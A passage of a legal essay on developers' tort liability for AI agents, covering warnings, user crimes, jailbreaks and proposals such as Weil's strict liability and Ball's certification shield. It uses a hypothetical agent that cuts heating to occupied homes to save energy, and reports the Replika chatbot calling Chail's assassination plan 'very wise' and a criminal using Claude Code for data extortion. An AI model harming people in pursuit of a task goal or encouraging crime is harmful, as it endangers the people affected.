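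Courts have long accepted similar evidence. Fabergé's officials knew that the cologne could burn, about 10% of the tyres in Goodyear's tests failed within half an hour at 95 to 100 miles per hour, and Tesla had its record of strikeouts. All of this evidence concerned the danger that actually hurt someone, and by that standard the AI companies' documents vary a lot in value. An executive's remark that AI could be catastrophic is almost no help to a jury deciding a case about boilers. A ban in a usage policy shows that somebody at the company thought of the misuse, but lawyers write lists of banned uses to be long, and comment m requires more than a conceivable misuse. A report that many customers had switched off approvals, together with a test in which the agent cut the heating to an occupied building, would be far more damaging to the developer. Reports of deliberate crimes by users raise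 further questions about responsibility, even where the developer plainly foresaw the crime.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, worry that this will discourage honesty. "Candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation," they write, and they expect companies' lawyers to push for more guarded statements. If they are right, the law would reward developers for looking for fewer problems and publishing less about them. That would be bad because deployers and users need this information to use agents safely.

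The worry is reasonable but somewhat overstated. Negligence covers what a developer should have known as well as what it did know, so silence is only a partial defence. If one company publishes a risk, a plaintiff can use the publication to argue that its competitors should have known about the risk too. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence also generally bars plaintiffs from using repairs or warnings made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. This encourages companies to fix problems after an accident, but it does not protect a developer that published a risk beforehand.

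Being open about a product's risks is most dangerous for a company when punitive damages are at stake, because VandeHei and Allen say these depend on whether the company knew of a danger and shipped the product anyway. In the Tesla case, the punitive award was almost five times the compensatory damages against the company. But the public statements that Tesla wanted to keep from the jury boasted about what its cars could do rather than warning about them, so the case gives companies more reason to avoid overselling a product than to avoid being honest about its risks.

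VandeHei and Allen also say the companies would likely answer that they often talked about the dangers and worked to reduce them. A jury might well accept this, depending on what the developer did with what it knew. Suppose the system card in the heating case had reported that the agent sometimes turned off essential services to save money. If the developer had responded by making the agent ask before it touched any heating, whatever the settings, the card would be good evidence of care. If it had published the finding but left the switch as it was, the tenant's lawyer would probably use the card to show the jury that the developer knew of the danger and didn't fix it.

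## Does the developer answer for users who commit crimes with an agent?

Suppose the manager in the heating case had acted deliberately rather than carelessly. He wants the tenant out so that the company can charge a higher rent, and he tells the agent to cut off the heating in that one flat until the tenant leaves. The agent does so, and the tenant ends up in hospital. The injury is the same, but the claim against the developer is much harder to win, because American judges are reluctant to make one party pay for a crime that someone else chose to commit.

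### Why a user's crime usually protects the developer

The developer would first argue that it had no duty to prevent the crime, because people generally don't have to stop others from committing crimes. Judge Russell (1996), in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.*, a case about the Oklahoma City bombing, described two exceptions in Oklahoma law. The first covers defendants with a special responsibility to the particular victim, such as a landlord's to a tenant. The second covers defendants whose own actions exposed the victim to a high degree of risk from other people's misconduct, if a reasonable person would have taken that risk into account. The property company is a landlord, so it easily fits the first exception. The developer has never dealt with the tenant, so the tenant would have to rely on the second and show that supplying the agent created such a risk.

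Even a developer that owed a duty could argue that the manager's crime was a superseding cause. Oklahoma courts accept this defence if the later act was independent of the defendant's conduct, sufficient by itself to cause the injury, and not reasonably foreseeable. An act is independent if it is "neither invited by nor an ordinary response to the original act". Judges are more willing to treat a crime as independent than to treat a careless mistake that way.

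An important exception is that a crime does not protect a defendant whose conduct was negligent because it made that crime likely. A hotel with broken locks can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, since burglars are the reason for having locks. H2O's *Proximate Cause*, a note in an online law casebook, traces this exception to sections 448 and 449 of the second Restatement. The third Restatement drops the word "superseding" but reaches much the same results. Under section 34 of its volume on physical and emotional harm, a defendant is liable for harm that results from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful, even if someone else's act intervened. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with, or permits, someone else's wrongdoing.

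The tenant would rely heavily on these sections. If the developer was careless to set no minimum temperature, it was because an occupant could get dangerously cold, and that is what happened. The developer would reply that a minimum temperature guards against mistakes, and that a malicious landlord is a different risk.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, argue that the third Restatement misstates the law on intervening wrongdoers. They imagine a car that stalls on a railway line because of a manufacturing defect. The train driver has plenty of time to stop but deliberately runs the car over. Under section 34, the manufacturer escapes liability only because a murderous train driver is as improbable as a sinkhole opening under the car. The driver's wickedness is irrelevant in itself. Goldberg and Zipursky think courts instead apply special limits on liability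 when a second wrongdoer inflicts the injury.

This disagreement matters for agents because crimes committed with them may become common. Each publicized incident would weaken a developer's defense that the crime was improbable, but would have much less effect on a defense that the crime was the criminal's own doing.

Goldberg and Zipursky seem to give the better account of the case law up to 2009. Courts had rejected claims that phone manufacturers should pay for crashes caused by distracted drivers. When a thief stole a car with the keys left in it and then hit someone, about twice as many states barred claims against the owner as allowed them, as even the Restatement's drafters acknowledged. New York's highest court refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for negligent marketing, saying that a defendant generally has no duty to control third persons, "even where as a practical matter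 defendant can exercise such control". A developer that could have closed a criminal's account will cite this rule in its defense.

### Two bombings and the fertiliser makers

The closest precedents for a general-purpose product that criminals turned into a weapon are two fertiliser cases. Both ended before trial, so the courts asked whether the plaintiffs could win even if their factual allegations were true.

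*Gaines-Tabb* arose from the 1995 bombing of the Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. Victims sued ICI, which they said had made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. They alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade of the chemical as ordinary fertiliser, through a farmers' cooperative in Kansas, without an additive that would have stopped it from detonating. They also alleged that ICI knew the danger. At an industry symposium in the early 1970s, attended by ICI employees, a speaker had pointed out that someone could drive a lorry-load of ammonium nitrate into a town.

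Judge Russell accepted that ICI could foresee that terrorists might use its product in a bomb somewhere in the United States. He still held that this bombing was unforeseeable as a matter of law, because the typical buyer was a farmer and ICI had no reason to suspect the customers of a rural cooperative. He thought that a company selling explosive-grade material labelled as such in New York or Washington would have had more reason to worry. So the labelling that the victims complained about helped ICI, which seems perverse. He also held that the bombing was independent of the sale, because the mere availability of a substance does not invite anyone to make a weapon from it.

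The second case concerned the bomb that killed six people at the World Trade Center in New York on February 26, 1993. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued three companies over the ammonium nitrate and urea in the bomb. Its argument about product design was strong. A patented process for making ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable, at little extra cost, had existed since 1968, and since 1985 anyone could use it for free. Several European countries had restricted ammonium nitrate fertiliser, and Peru had banned its sale in 1992 after repeated bombings by the Shining Path, a guerrilla group.

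The Port Authority lost anyway. In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, Judge Roth (1999) wrote for a federal appeals court that the makers owed no duty under New Jersey or New York law. The fertilisers were raw materials, harmless until the terrorists mixed them with other substances, and the makers had no control over them after the sale. The bombing was also wholly unrelated to the products' purpose. On foreseeability, the court considered an accidental explosion fifty years earlier, one bombing in the United States almost thirty years earlier, and scattered attacks abroad. It held that no reasonable jury could find that these made the attack more than a "remote or theoretical possibility". It also held that the terrorists' crime was a superseding cause, citing the 1998 federal appeals decision that upheld the dismissal of *Gaines-Tabb*.

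The foreseeability ruling is the least convincing part of *Arcadian*. Governments do not usually ban fertiliser over a theoretical risk, and the Oklahoma City bombing came only two years after the World Trade Center bombing. A court could hardly have told a third set of victims that such an attack was unforeseeable. Judge Hoeveler, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that both decisions rested on lack of foreseeability, a "slender and temporal reed". He left open whether experience, and the failure to use available safeguards, would in time create new duties for manufacturers.

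But some of the court's reasoning does not depend on foreseeability. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson*, a case under New York law that Roth relied on, someone had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a shop's shelves. The manufacturer had no duty to design its product to frustrate criminal tampering, even though the same thing had happened to the same product four years earlier. In a state that follows *Elsroth*, a long record of similar crimes may not be enough to make a developer liable.

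### Why these claims move away from warnings

Both sets of plaintiffs also claimed failure to warn, and those claims were even weaker. The *Gaines-Tabb* plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that the bombers had tested the ammonium nitrate, so the bombers already knew what they would have learned from a more honest label. The Port Authority argued that the makers should have told distributors to check that buyers had a lawful purpose, not that anyone should have warned the terrorists. The court found no precedent for such a duty, and thought that people who had gone to such lengths would probably have evaded the checks.

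A warning prevents harm by informing someone who wants to avoid it. If the manual in the heating case had included a warning that the agent can make a flat dangerously cold, the careless manager might have left the confirmation step on, but the malicious manager would have learned that his plan would work. The confirmation step would not stop him either, because he would approve the action.

Victims of crime therefore need to point to precautions that work against people with bad intentions. A minimum temperature would have protected the tenant from both managers. Other designs make an agent refuse certain tasks. Access checks make customers prove who they are, or restrict risky functions to customers the developer has vetted. With monitoring, the developer looks for signs of crime in how people use the agent and can close the account. A warning can still be useful if it goes to the intended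 victim, who has good reason to heed it, but the developer has to notice the attack first.

The fertiliser makers could have used the additive and perhaps arranged some checks on buyers, but they could not have monitored a bag after it left the warehouse.

### What is different about an agent

Many developers run their agents on their own servers, keep records of what the agents do, and can cut off a customer within seconds. This gives victims an argument from negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for letting a person they know to be unfit use a dangerous thing, almost always a car or a gun. Goldberg and Zipursky explain that this liability depends on the owner's continuing power to permit or forbid the use. That is why most states that have considered the question do not apply it to an outright sale. An agent that runs on the developer's servers is more like a lent car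 than a sold one, because the developer can still stop the customer from using it.

The argument is strongest when the developer knew about the particular customer. If its monitoring had flagged an account for extortion and the developer left it open, a jury might well see that as little different from handing car keys to a drunk. The argument is much weaker when the developer knew only that some of its millions of customers were probably criminals. Goldberg and Zipursky note that car manufacturers have no duty to tell dealers to turn away incompetent drivers, even though they know some of their cars will go to such drivers.

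Holding developers liable only for crimes they actually knew about would discourage them from monitoring users. Courts could also hold them liable for crimes they should have noticed, but would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable. Monitoring costs money, intrudes on honest customers' privacy and produces false alarms, and criminals disguise what they are doing.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and then demanded money for not publishing it. Anthropic banned the accounts and built new tools to detect similar activity.

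The report is of limited use to the organisations that suffered these thefts, because it proves only that Anthropic could detect such a crime eventually, and they would need evidence that it should have done so sooner. It is more useful to later victims of the same kind of attack. As the *Arcadian* court described New Jersey's test, foreseeability depends on what manufacturers could reasonably have anticipated in light of "the general experience within the industry", so one manufacturer's knowledge is not decisive. But if several developers report the same abuse within a year or two, a judge could not fairly compare that with a handful of explosions over five decades.

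The makers' point about raw materials is also harder for a developer to use, because nobody has to transform an agent into something else before it can help with a crime. As delivered, it may do much of the work itself. The developer has a better reply when the user had to jailbreak the agent, meaning trick it into ignoring its safeguards. The court in *Arcadian* relied on a New York decision, *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, in which the manufacturer of a machine was not liable after someone removed its safety guards, however foreseeable that was. A developer would argue that jailbreaking an agent is the same as removing those guards.

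A developer may still be liable when a user is to blame for a jailbreak. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, but he would also hold developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. *Operational Agency* (2026) similarly argues that in copyright infringement, a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, but a developer that carelessly built an easily exploited tool may still share liability. Copyright has its own rules about helping infringers, so this reasoning does not transfer directly to injuries. Still, a court could sensibly ask how hard the safeguard was to defeat, since one that a polite lie can bypass offers little protection compared with a steel machine guard that takes tools and effort to remove.

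Unlike fertiliser, an agent can also encourage a crime. Krook recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika in 2021 that he intended to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested Chail carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he committed the crime. This was a criminal case about a chatbot, and the judge did not focus on the company's liability. But under the Oklahoma test, a crime is independent only if the defendant's conduct did not invite it, and a developer would have trouble showing that with a transcript like Chail's in evidence.

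None of this helps much against a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. After the release, the developer has about as much control over how the model is used as the fertiliser makers had over their product. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such developers often cannot monitor use, and that malicious users can remove other safeguards, frequently at little cost. A victim could argue that publishing the weights was careless. Unless that argument succeeds, a developer that gives up the means of preventing crime is in a better legal position than one that keeps them.

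Victims face two further obstacles even when the developer kept control. A criminal blocked by one developer might have used a competitor's agent or committed the crime without one, so victims may find it hard to prove that blocking would have prevented the harm. Extortion and fraud also mostly cause financial loss, so the economic loss rule is again an obstacle. The tenant is in a better position than most victims because the injury was bodily and the landlord needed this agent's access to the boiler.

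### Broad liability or a shield

Commentators disagree about whether the law should make these claims easier or rule them out. Law professor Gabriel Weil argues for broad liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat building and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, so that developers pay for the harm it causes even if they took reasonable care. He would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a catastrophe too large for anyone to insure or pay for.

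Weil's argument is mainly about incentives. Under negligence law, the victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, but the developer knows far more than any victim or judge about what precautions are possible. A developer that has to pay for all the harm has a reason to look for precautions that nobody outside the company would think of.

Ball would instead protect developers of the most advanced AI from tort claims over what users do with their models, provided the developers accept outside supervision. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify these developers and hold them to a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands. Joining would be voluntary. Certified developers could still face civil rights and consumer protection claims, and the scheme would not apply to robots or self-driving cars.

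Ball's argument is also partly about incentives. He lists work that only the developer can take primary responsibility for, including monitoring usage and resisting jailbreaks. Much of this work needs research and scarce computing power. Developers would do it more efficiently if they shared information, but sharing it directly with competitors may breach antitrust law. A certifying body could pass the information between them. Several such bodies could try different standards, and Ball expects them to compete on cost and on how they verify compliance.

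To compare the two proposals using invented figures, suppose that crimes committed with an agent cost victims $30 million a year, and that $4 million of monitoring would prevent a third of this. Under ordinary negligence, if courts recognised a duty, a developer would monitor, because otherwise it could owe the $10 million that monitoring would have prevented. Victims would bear the other $20 million. Under Weil's rule, the developer would monitor and also pay the $20 million, so it would keep looking for ways to reduce that sum. Under Ball's scheme, it would monitor if its certifier required it to, and victims would again bear the $20 million unless they could recover it from the criminal. Ball's scheme therefore differs from negligence mainly in who decides how much monitoring is enough, a certifier beforehand or a jury afterwards.

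Weil's case is weakest where the user is a criminal. A developer receives only part of the benefit that honest users get from a capable agent, so if it had to pay for all the harm that dishonest users cause, it might withdraw functions that do far more good than harm. Weil's reasoning would also make fertiliser makers pay for bombings. His case faces a doctrinal problem too. The victims in *Gaines-Tabb* argued abnormally dangerous activity, but Judge Russell rejected the theory because Oklahoma applied it only to people who use explosives, and he did not think it would extend to companies that sell them. A developer that runs the agent itself could arguably count as a user rather than a seller, but that argument is untested.

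The weak point of Ball's proposal is that developers choose their certifier, so a lenient one may attract more business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar reason to please the banks that paid them. Ball anticipates a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. But if those safeguards fail, the victim of a crime that better monitoring would have stopped has no claim against the developer, and no jury hears evidence that the standard was too low.

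Developers also won't accept stricter supervision unless the shield adds useful protection. If courts follow *Arcadian*, developers already have most of the protection they need against claims over deliberate crimes, and certification would mainly help them with claims over careless misuse. They would have much more reason to seek certification if courts first moved somewhat towards Weil's position.

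## What makes a warning about an AI agent adequate?

A better warning might have stopped the careless manager, who only wanted lower energy bills. The developer gave an instruction to leave the confirmation step on but didn't explain why. Whether that was enough depends on rules that courts developed mostly for machinery, drugs and household products, and the most useful precedent is a case about a meat grinder.

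### The grinder without its guard

In September 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently immigrated to the United States, was feeding meat into a commercial grinder at a grocery store called Super Associated. He had worked there for a week and had used the grinder two or three times, but nobody had trained him on it. The grinder caught his right hand, and he lost the hand and his lower forearm.

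Hobart Corporation made and sold the grinder in 1961 with a guard that kept hands away from the mechanism, but with no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart later learned that a significant number of buyers had removed their guards, and in 1962 it began putting warnings about this on its grinders. According to Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, three rivets held this grinder's guard on, and it apparently stayed there for more than 30 years, until someone at Super removed it a few weeks before the accident.

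Liriano sued Hobart, which brought Super into the case. The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn. On that claim the jury found for Liriano and assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to Super. It assigned nothing to Liriano, which the judge thought unreasonable, so she held a second trial on his share of the responsibility alone. The second verdict put that share at one third. If the original split applies to the other two thirds, Hobart's share was about 3.3% of the whole and Super's about 63.3%.

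Hobart argued on appeal that *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice*, the New York decision about removed guards that later helped the fertiliser makers, should defeat the warning claim as well as the design claim. In a 1998 opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, New York's highest court held that a warning claim can survive even when *Robinson* defeats the design claim. The judges reasoned that no designer can anticipate and defeat every later alteration, but a label costs little, and the manufacturer is best placed to learn what buyers are doing to its machines. They added that a missing warning may not count as the cause if the injured person already knew of the danger or helped to remove the safety device.

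The case then returned to the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, where Hobart argued that everyone knows a meat grinder is dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corporation* (1999), the court upheld the verdict. Judge Calabresi explained that a warning can not only point out a danger but also tell people that they don't have to accept it. A driver who can see a steep hill doesn't need a sign about it, but could still use one about a flatter detour. Similarly, a new worker might know that the grinder could take his hand off but not that it was supposed to have a guard, or that he could ask for one.

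Judge Newman agreed with the result but noticed an odd incentive. A manufacturer that fits a guard might be liable after someone removes it, while one that never fitted a guard might escape a warning claim because the danger was obvious. He doubted that manufacturers would stop fitting guards for this reason, since they could avoid the liability with a cheap notice. The same reasoning applies to a developer that wonders whether offering a confirmation step has made its position worse. If its agent never asked for approval, the developer would face a design claim that is easy for a plaintiff to make.

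Liriano's case applies quite well to users who switch off confirmations. In one respect an agent's developer is worse off than Hobart, because someone had to destroy rivets to remove Hobart's guard, while a user only has to change a setting that the developer provided. Under a separate New York rule, from *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the design claim survives along with the warning claim if the manufacturer purposely built the product to work without a safety feature. In *Miller v. Anetsberger Bros.*, users could disable the safety switch on a pizza-dough roller. The jury found nothing wrong with the design but held the manufacturer liable for failing to warn. It could consider how easy the switch was to disable, how convenient this made cleaning, and what the manufacturer knew about it. People turn off an agent's confirmations because approving every step is tedious, and the developer presumably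 knows this.

Plaintiffs still lose many of these cases. In *Barnes v. Pine Tree Machinery*, a New York decision on FindLaw, the court dismissed the claim of a worker injured by a wire-stripping machine. Someone had removed its guards, but the machine had a label warning against using it without one, and the worker admitted that he knew the danger. Winston & Strawn's *Second Circuit Upholds Dismissal in Meat Grinder Injury Case* describes a 2024 decision against a butcher's apprentice who lost his arm after colleagues removed a guard to work faster. The developer's instruction to leave the confirmation step on closely resembles the label in *Barnes*. The tenant's best answer is that the worker knew what an unguarded machine could do to him, whereas the manager may not have known that the agent would turn off the heating.

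### What a warning has to do

Courts have no fixed checklist for deciding whether a warning is adequate. Most disputes are about which dangers the manufacturer disclosed, how specifically and visibly it disclosed them, and whether the warning reached the right person in time.

New York's duty to warn, like Maryland's in the cologne case, covers hidden dangers. It also extends to unintended uses that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. If an agent is sold with a setting that turns off confirmations, the duty surely covers what the agent may do once someone turns them off.

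The tyre label in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, is a good example of a specific and prominent warning. Goodrich's label on the 16-inch tyre had red and yellow highlights and a drawing of a worker thrown into the air. It warned against mounting the tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, explained that the tyre could burst "with explosive force", and listed the equipment to use. The injured man did not claim that the label was inadequate.

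The car jack in an Eleventh Circuit case had much weaker warnings. A yellow sticker on it referred users to the instructions but did not explain the jack's two lifting points. The instructions showed these only in small drawings, without highlighting them. The user could not read, although he understood that yellow meant a warning.

A warning can also be in the wrong place. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 case in the federal district court in New Hampshire, a man fell from the back of a golf car whose only warning about riding there was a decal on the dashboard. The manufacturer, Textron, acknowledged that the decal would not warn someone on the back. An agent's developer makes a similar mistake if it warns the technician who installs the agent but not the manager who later changes the settings.

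The language of a warning also matters. Liriano could not read English, so an English label might not have helped him. California nevertheless lets drug makers warn only in English, according to Advocate's *When that which is supposed to heal, does more harm than good*. The developer of an agent that takes instructions in Spanish would have less excuse for warning only in English, since translation costs the developer almost nothing.

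Manufacturers don't have to warn of obvious dangers, because a warning would tell people nothing new. Judges have long disagreed about how to apply this rule. In 1898 a pedestrian in Boston fell into a coal hole, and Justice Holmes thought the heap of coal beside it was warning enough. Justice Knowlton, dissenting, pointed out that it was dark, the street was crowded, and the woman had just arrived from Spain and had never seen coal delivered that way. New York courts now lean towards Knowlton's view and usually let a jury decide whether a danger was obvious. They also hold that the obviousness of a danger does not excuse a failure to warn of its hidden aspects. The risk to the tenant's heating is one such aspect, much like tread separation in the Mercury case.

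The exception for obvious dangers also keeps the number of warnings down. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products*, which Bowbeer and Killoran quote, a federal appeals court observed that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". After an accident, adding the one missing sentence always seems to have no downside, because nobody counts the other sentences that different victims would have wanted.

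The number of warnings is a serious problem for a general-purpose agent. If an agent can connect to 200 kinds of system and each has five serious risks, a complete manual would need a thousand warnings. But software can show each customer only the warnings that apply to the systems that customer has connected, which a printed label can't do. A property company, for example, needs warnings about boilers and door locks but not about share trading. A court should therefore be less sympathetic to a developer that blames a missing warning on lack of space.

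### Would the manager have listened?

The tenant must also prove causation, meaning that an adequate warning would probably have changed what the manager did. Direct evidence of this is rarely reliable, because even a sincere manager is likely to say in hindsight that he would have left the confirmation step on.

Many states help plaintiffs with the heeding presumption, under which courts assume that the user would have followed an adequate warning. It usually works in two steps:

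- Once the tenant shows that the warning was inadequate, the law assumes that the manager would have followed a better one, and the developer must produce evidence that he would not.
- If the developer produces such evidence, the presumption drops out, and the tenant has to persuade the jury in the ordinary way.

Evidence about the user's character or condition can count against the presumption. The dissent in *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz*, a Texas case, quotes a list that includes users who were illiterate, intoxicated, irresponsible or "lax in judgment". A manager who ignores an express instruction is arguably lax in judgment.

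The majority opinion in the Texas Supreme Court's *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994) gives the developer an even better argument. A tanker truck had overturned after a tyre blew out, and the accident would not have happened if people had followed the instructions General Motors supplied. The court reversed a judgment against the company, which supports the developer's claim that the manager would have ignored a longer warning too. The tenant can reply that people treat an instruction without a reason as a formality, and that a manager who clicks past "leave this on" might stop if told he could put someone in hospital. That seems right for most people, but may not be for this manager.

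New York has no formal heeding presumption, according to Bowbeer and Killoran, but the Second Circuit reached nearly the same result in Liriano's case. Calabresi reasoned that leaving out the warning was careless because the omission tended to cause this kind of injury. The injury was therefore some evidence of causation, and Hobart had to produce evidence that the missing warning was not the cause.

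Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a law-firm partner, think this was absurd on the facts, because a label would have had to last for 30 years and another label on the same grinder had already disappeared. Research also gives courts little reason to assume that people obey labels. Bowbeer and Killoran also argue that presumptions normally help the party with less access to the evidence, but a manufacturer knows less than the user about what the user would have done.

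Their last argument works for grinders but is weak for many agents, because an agent's developer may have a log of every notice the manager saw and how quickly he dismissed it. If he clicked through the last eleven notices in under a second each, the developer has strong evidence against the presumption. If he stopped and changed his mind whenever a notice mentioned physical danger, the tenant has nearly proved causation. The tenant's lawyer should ask for that log early.

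### Where a developer can put a warning

An agent's developer has more places to warn than a toolmaker does, and they are not equally useful.

| Place | What a warning there can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Gives buyers realistic expectations before they choose the agent | Has little room for specific risks, and the user may never see it |
| Terms of service | Set out the customer's responsibilities and divide risk by contract | Few users read them, and a third party never agreed to them |
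| Documentation | Explains each risk and safe setting in full to whoever installs the agent | May not reach an employee who changes a setting months later |
| System card | Gives experts test results and known failures | Covers the model in general, not one customer's boilers, and most users never open it |
| Set-up screen | Reaches the person who connects the agent to a system, while they choose its permissions | Comes too early for a different person who changes those permissions |
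| Prompt at the moment of action | Gives the person deciding a specific warning in time to use it | Loses force if it appears constantly, and disappears once the user turns prompts off |

The last row shows a mistake that developers could easily make. If they put the only warning about heating in the prompt that asks for approval, the manager will stop seeing it once he turns off the prompts. So the most important place for a warning is next to the switch that turns them off.

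The law firm McCarter & English similarly advises companies that pointing users to an online use policy may not be enough, and that clear confirmation messages matter most when a system relies on a person as its failsafe.

Terms of service are the weakest place for a warning if they only tell the customer to supervise the agent. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that AI companies use contracts to make consumers "supervise AI they do not and cannot understand", and that the supervisor then serves as a shield against liability. Such a clause makes the property company responsible for supervising the agent without giving it the information it needs to do so. The clause may still help the developer in a dispute with the property company, but it does not protect the tenant.

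Advertising can also undo a warning given elsewhere, an argument familiar from drug cases. In *Stevens v Parke Davis*, a California case from 1973, the family of a woman who had died sued the maker of the antibiotic Chloromycetin for overpromoting it. The company had given away calendars and rulers with the drug's name on them and run full-page advertisements in medical journals, none of which mentioned its dangers. The abstract in Public Citizen's *New article on failure-to-warn tort liability in drug cases* describes sales representatives who play down the official warnings, often without doctors noticing the effect. Yet drug companies can often win before trial by relying on the printed insert alone.

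For agents, the argument should be strongest where the promotion contradicts the warning. A reader could believe a vague boast like "Works for any business" and still leave the confirmation step on. But if a developer advertises that its agent "Runs your buildings while you sleep" and its manual tells users to approve every action, users can't follow the manual while using the agent as advertised. A jury could reasonably find that the more prominent advertisement overrode the warning. The tenant would still need evidence that the advertisement influenced the manager or the company, which was a weak point for the victims in the Tesla case.

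### Two warnings for the heating controls

Drafting the missing warning, as Henderson and Twerski would require the tenant to do, is a useful exercise even where the law does not demand it. Suppose first that the installation guide had included this:

> AI can make mistakes. Leave confirmations on and review important actions.

This is a poor warning. Its first sentence tells the manager something he already knows. The second repeats the instruction he disregarded, but still doesn't give a reason for it or specify which actions are important. The warning also appears in a guide he may never have opened. The developer could argue that it is clear and brief, and in California a clear and unambiguous warning defeats a failure-to-warn claim, according to Advocate. But only the instruction is clear, and a court would have to read it generously to treat it as a warning about cold flats.

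Now suppose that the developer's tests had shown the agent turning off heating to save energy, and that the manager had seen this when he reached for the switch:

> With confirmations off, this agent can turn off heating without asking you. In our tests, it sometimes did this in occupied homes to save energy. Cold can make people seriously ill. You can keep confirmations on for heating and turn them off for everything else.

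This warning is much better because it names the danger, the circumstances and the possible injury, and it reaches the right person, the manager, just before he decides. Its last sentence works like the detour sign in Liriano's case, offering him nearly all the convenience he wanted without the risk. That also helps with causation, because a jury will more easily believe that he would have taken an easy alternative than that he would have gone back to approving everything.

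This warning has weaknesses. The developer can show it only if its software recognises that the agent controls heating, and a customer might have connected the boiler through a generic interface. The manager might click past the warning, so the developer would be wise to notify the property company's administrator as well. The sentence about tests is an admission that the developer knew of the danger, but without it the danger would sound like a remote possibility that a lawyer had insisted on mentioning.

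### Warning people after the sale

Suppose instead that the developer discovered the problem only after the property company had bought the agent. Under section 10 of the products Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have done so, and most states accept some version of this duty. The plaintiff must show four things:

- The seller knew, or should have known, that the product posed a substantial risk of harm.
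- The seller could identify the people to warn and could reasonably assume that they were unaware of the risk.
- The seller could get a warning to them, and they could act on it.
- The risk was great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Manufacturers dread the duty to warn after a sale because finding and contacting users years later often costs a great deal. Law Journal Newsletters (2003) quotes Henderson and Twerski calling it a "monster duty" and joking that the words "post-sale warnings" on a screen turn industry representatives "ashen white". The commentary to section 10 is cautious for the same reason. Hobart would have had a hard time finding the later owner of Liriano's grinder. Bowbeer and Killoran report that Hobart originally sold the grinder to an A&P supermarket, and that Super acquired it many years later.

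*Jenks*, the golf-car case, was easier for the plaintiffs. Textron sold the car to a dealer in 2001, and the accident happened in July 2006. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died falling from another Textron car asked the company to put a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently did not share the information within the company. Textron also knew who owned the car, because the dealer used to ask it for replacement decals. The judge predicted that New Hampshire would recognise the duty and allowed evidence on it at trial.

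A developer that hosts its own agent would satisfy most of these conditions almost automatically. It may know which customers have turned confirmations off, which have connected heating systems, and how to reach them. If 10,000 customers have turned confirmations off and 300 of these control heating, it can send those 300 a notice the same afternoon. The cost behind the Restatement's caution has mostly gone. In a New York appeal on FindLaw, a manufacturer had learned that a customer planned to modify a machine so that its safety devices wouldn't work. The court left open, as a question of fact, whether the manufacturer had then given an adequate warning. An agent's developer may similarly learn that a customer is disabling a safeguard when the customer turns confirmations off.

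It is less clear whether a signal in a log counts as the developer's knowledge, because its staff may never have looked at it. That might not matter in New Jersey, where, as Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains, the duty to warn extends to dangers a manufacturer reasonably should discover later. But some business customers don't allow the developer to inspect their data, and a developer that has released its model for download may not know who is using it. Section 10 requires much less of developers in that position.

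Updates add to the developer's burden, because a new version may save energy more aggressively than the last one and make an earlier warning inaccurate. Where the customer pays a monthly subscription, the tenant could argue that the developer is still supplying the product, so there is no "after the sale" and the developer owes an ordinary, up-to-date warning each day.

### When a good warning is not enough

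Even the better warning would not necessarily protect the developer from a design claim. Under comment l to section 2 of the products Restatement, a warning is not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". A manufacturer that can reasonably remove a risk by design generally has to do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves a significant part of the risk in place. In the comment's example, a worker slips on the back step of a garbage truck and gets his foot caught in the compactor. Large red letters tell workers to keep their hands and feet away, but a warning cannot prevent an accidental slip.

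The tyre case is an example in which nobody criticised the warning. Roberto Martinez ignored Goodrich's warning label and mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. He had just taken a 16-inch tyre off that rim, so he thought the new one matched. A warning about mismatched sizes is little help to someone who doesn't know he has a mismatch. His expert testified that a stronger wire bead, the part that holds the tyre to the rim, would have prevented the explosion. Competitors had used such a bead since the late 1970s or early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it on one of its own tyres a year after making this one. The jury held Goodrich fully responsible and awarded $5.5 million in actual damages. A lower appeals court struck out the punitive damages, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the finding that the tyre was defective. The dissenting judges thought the label made the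 tyre reasonably safe, while the majority treated it as only one factor for the jury to weigh.

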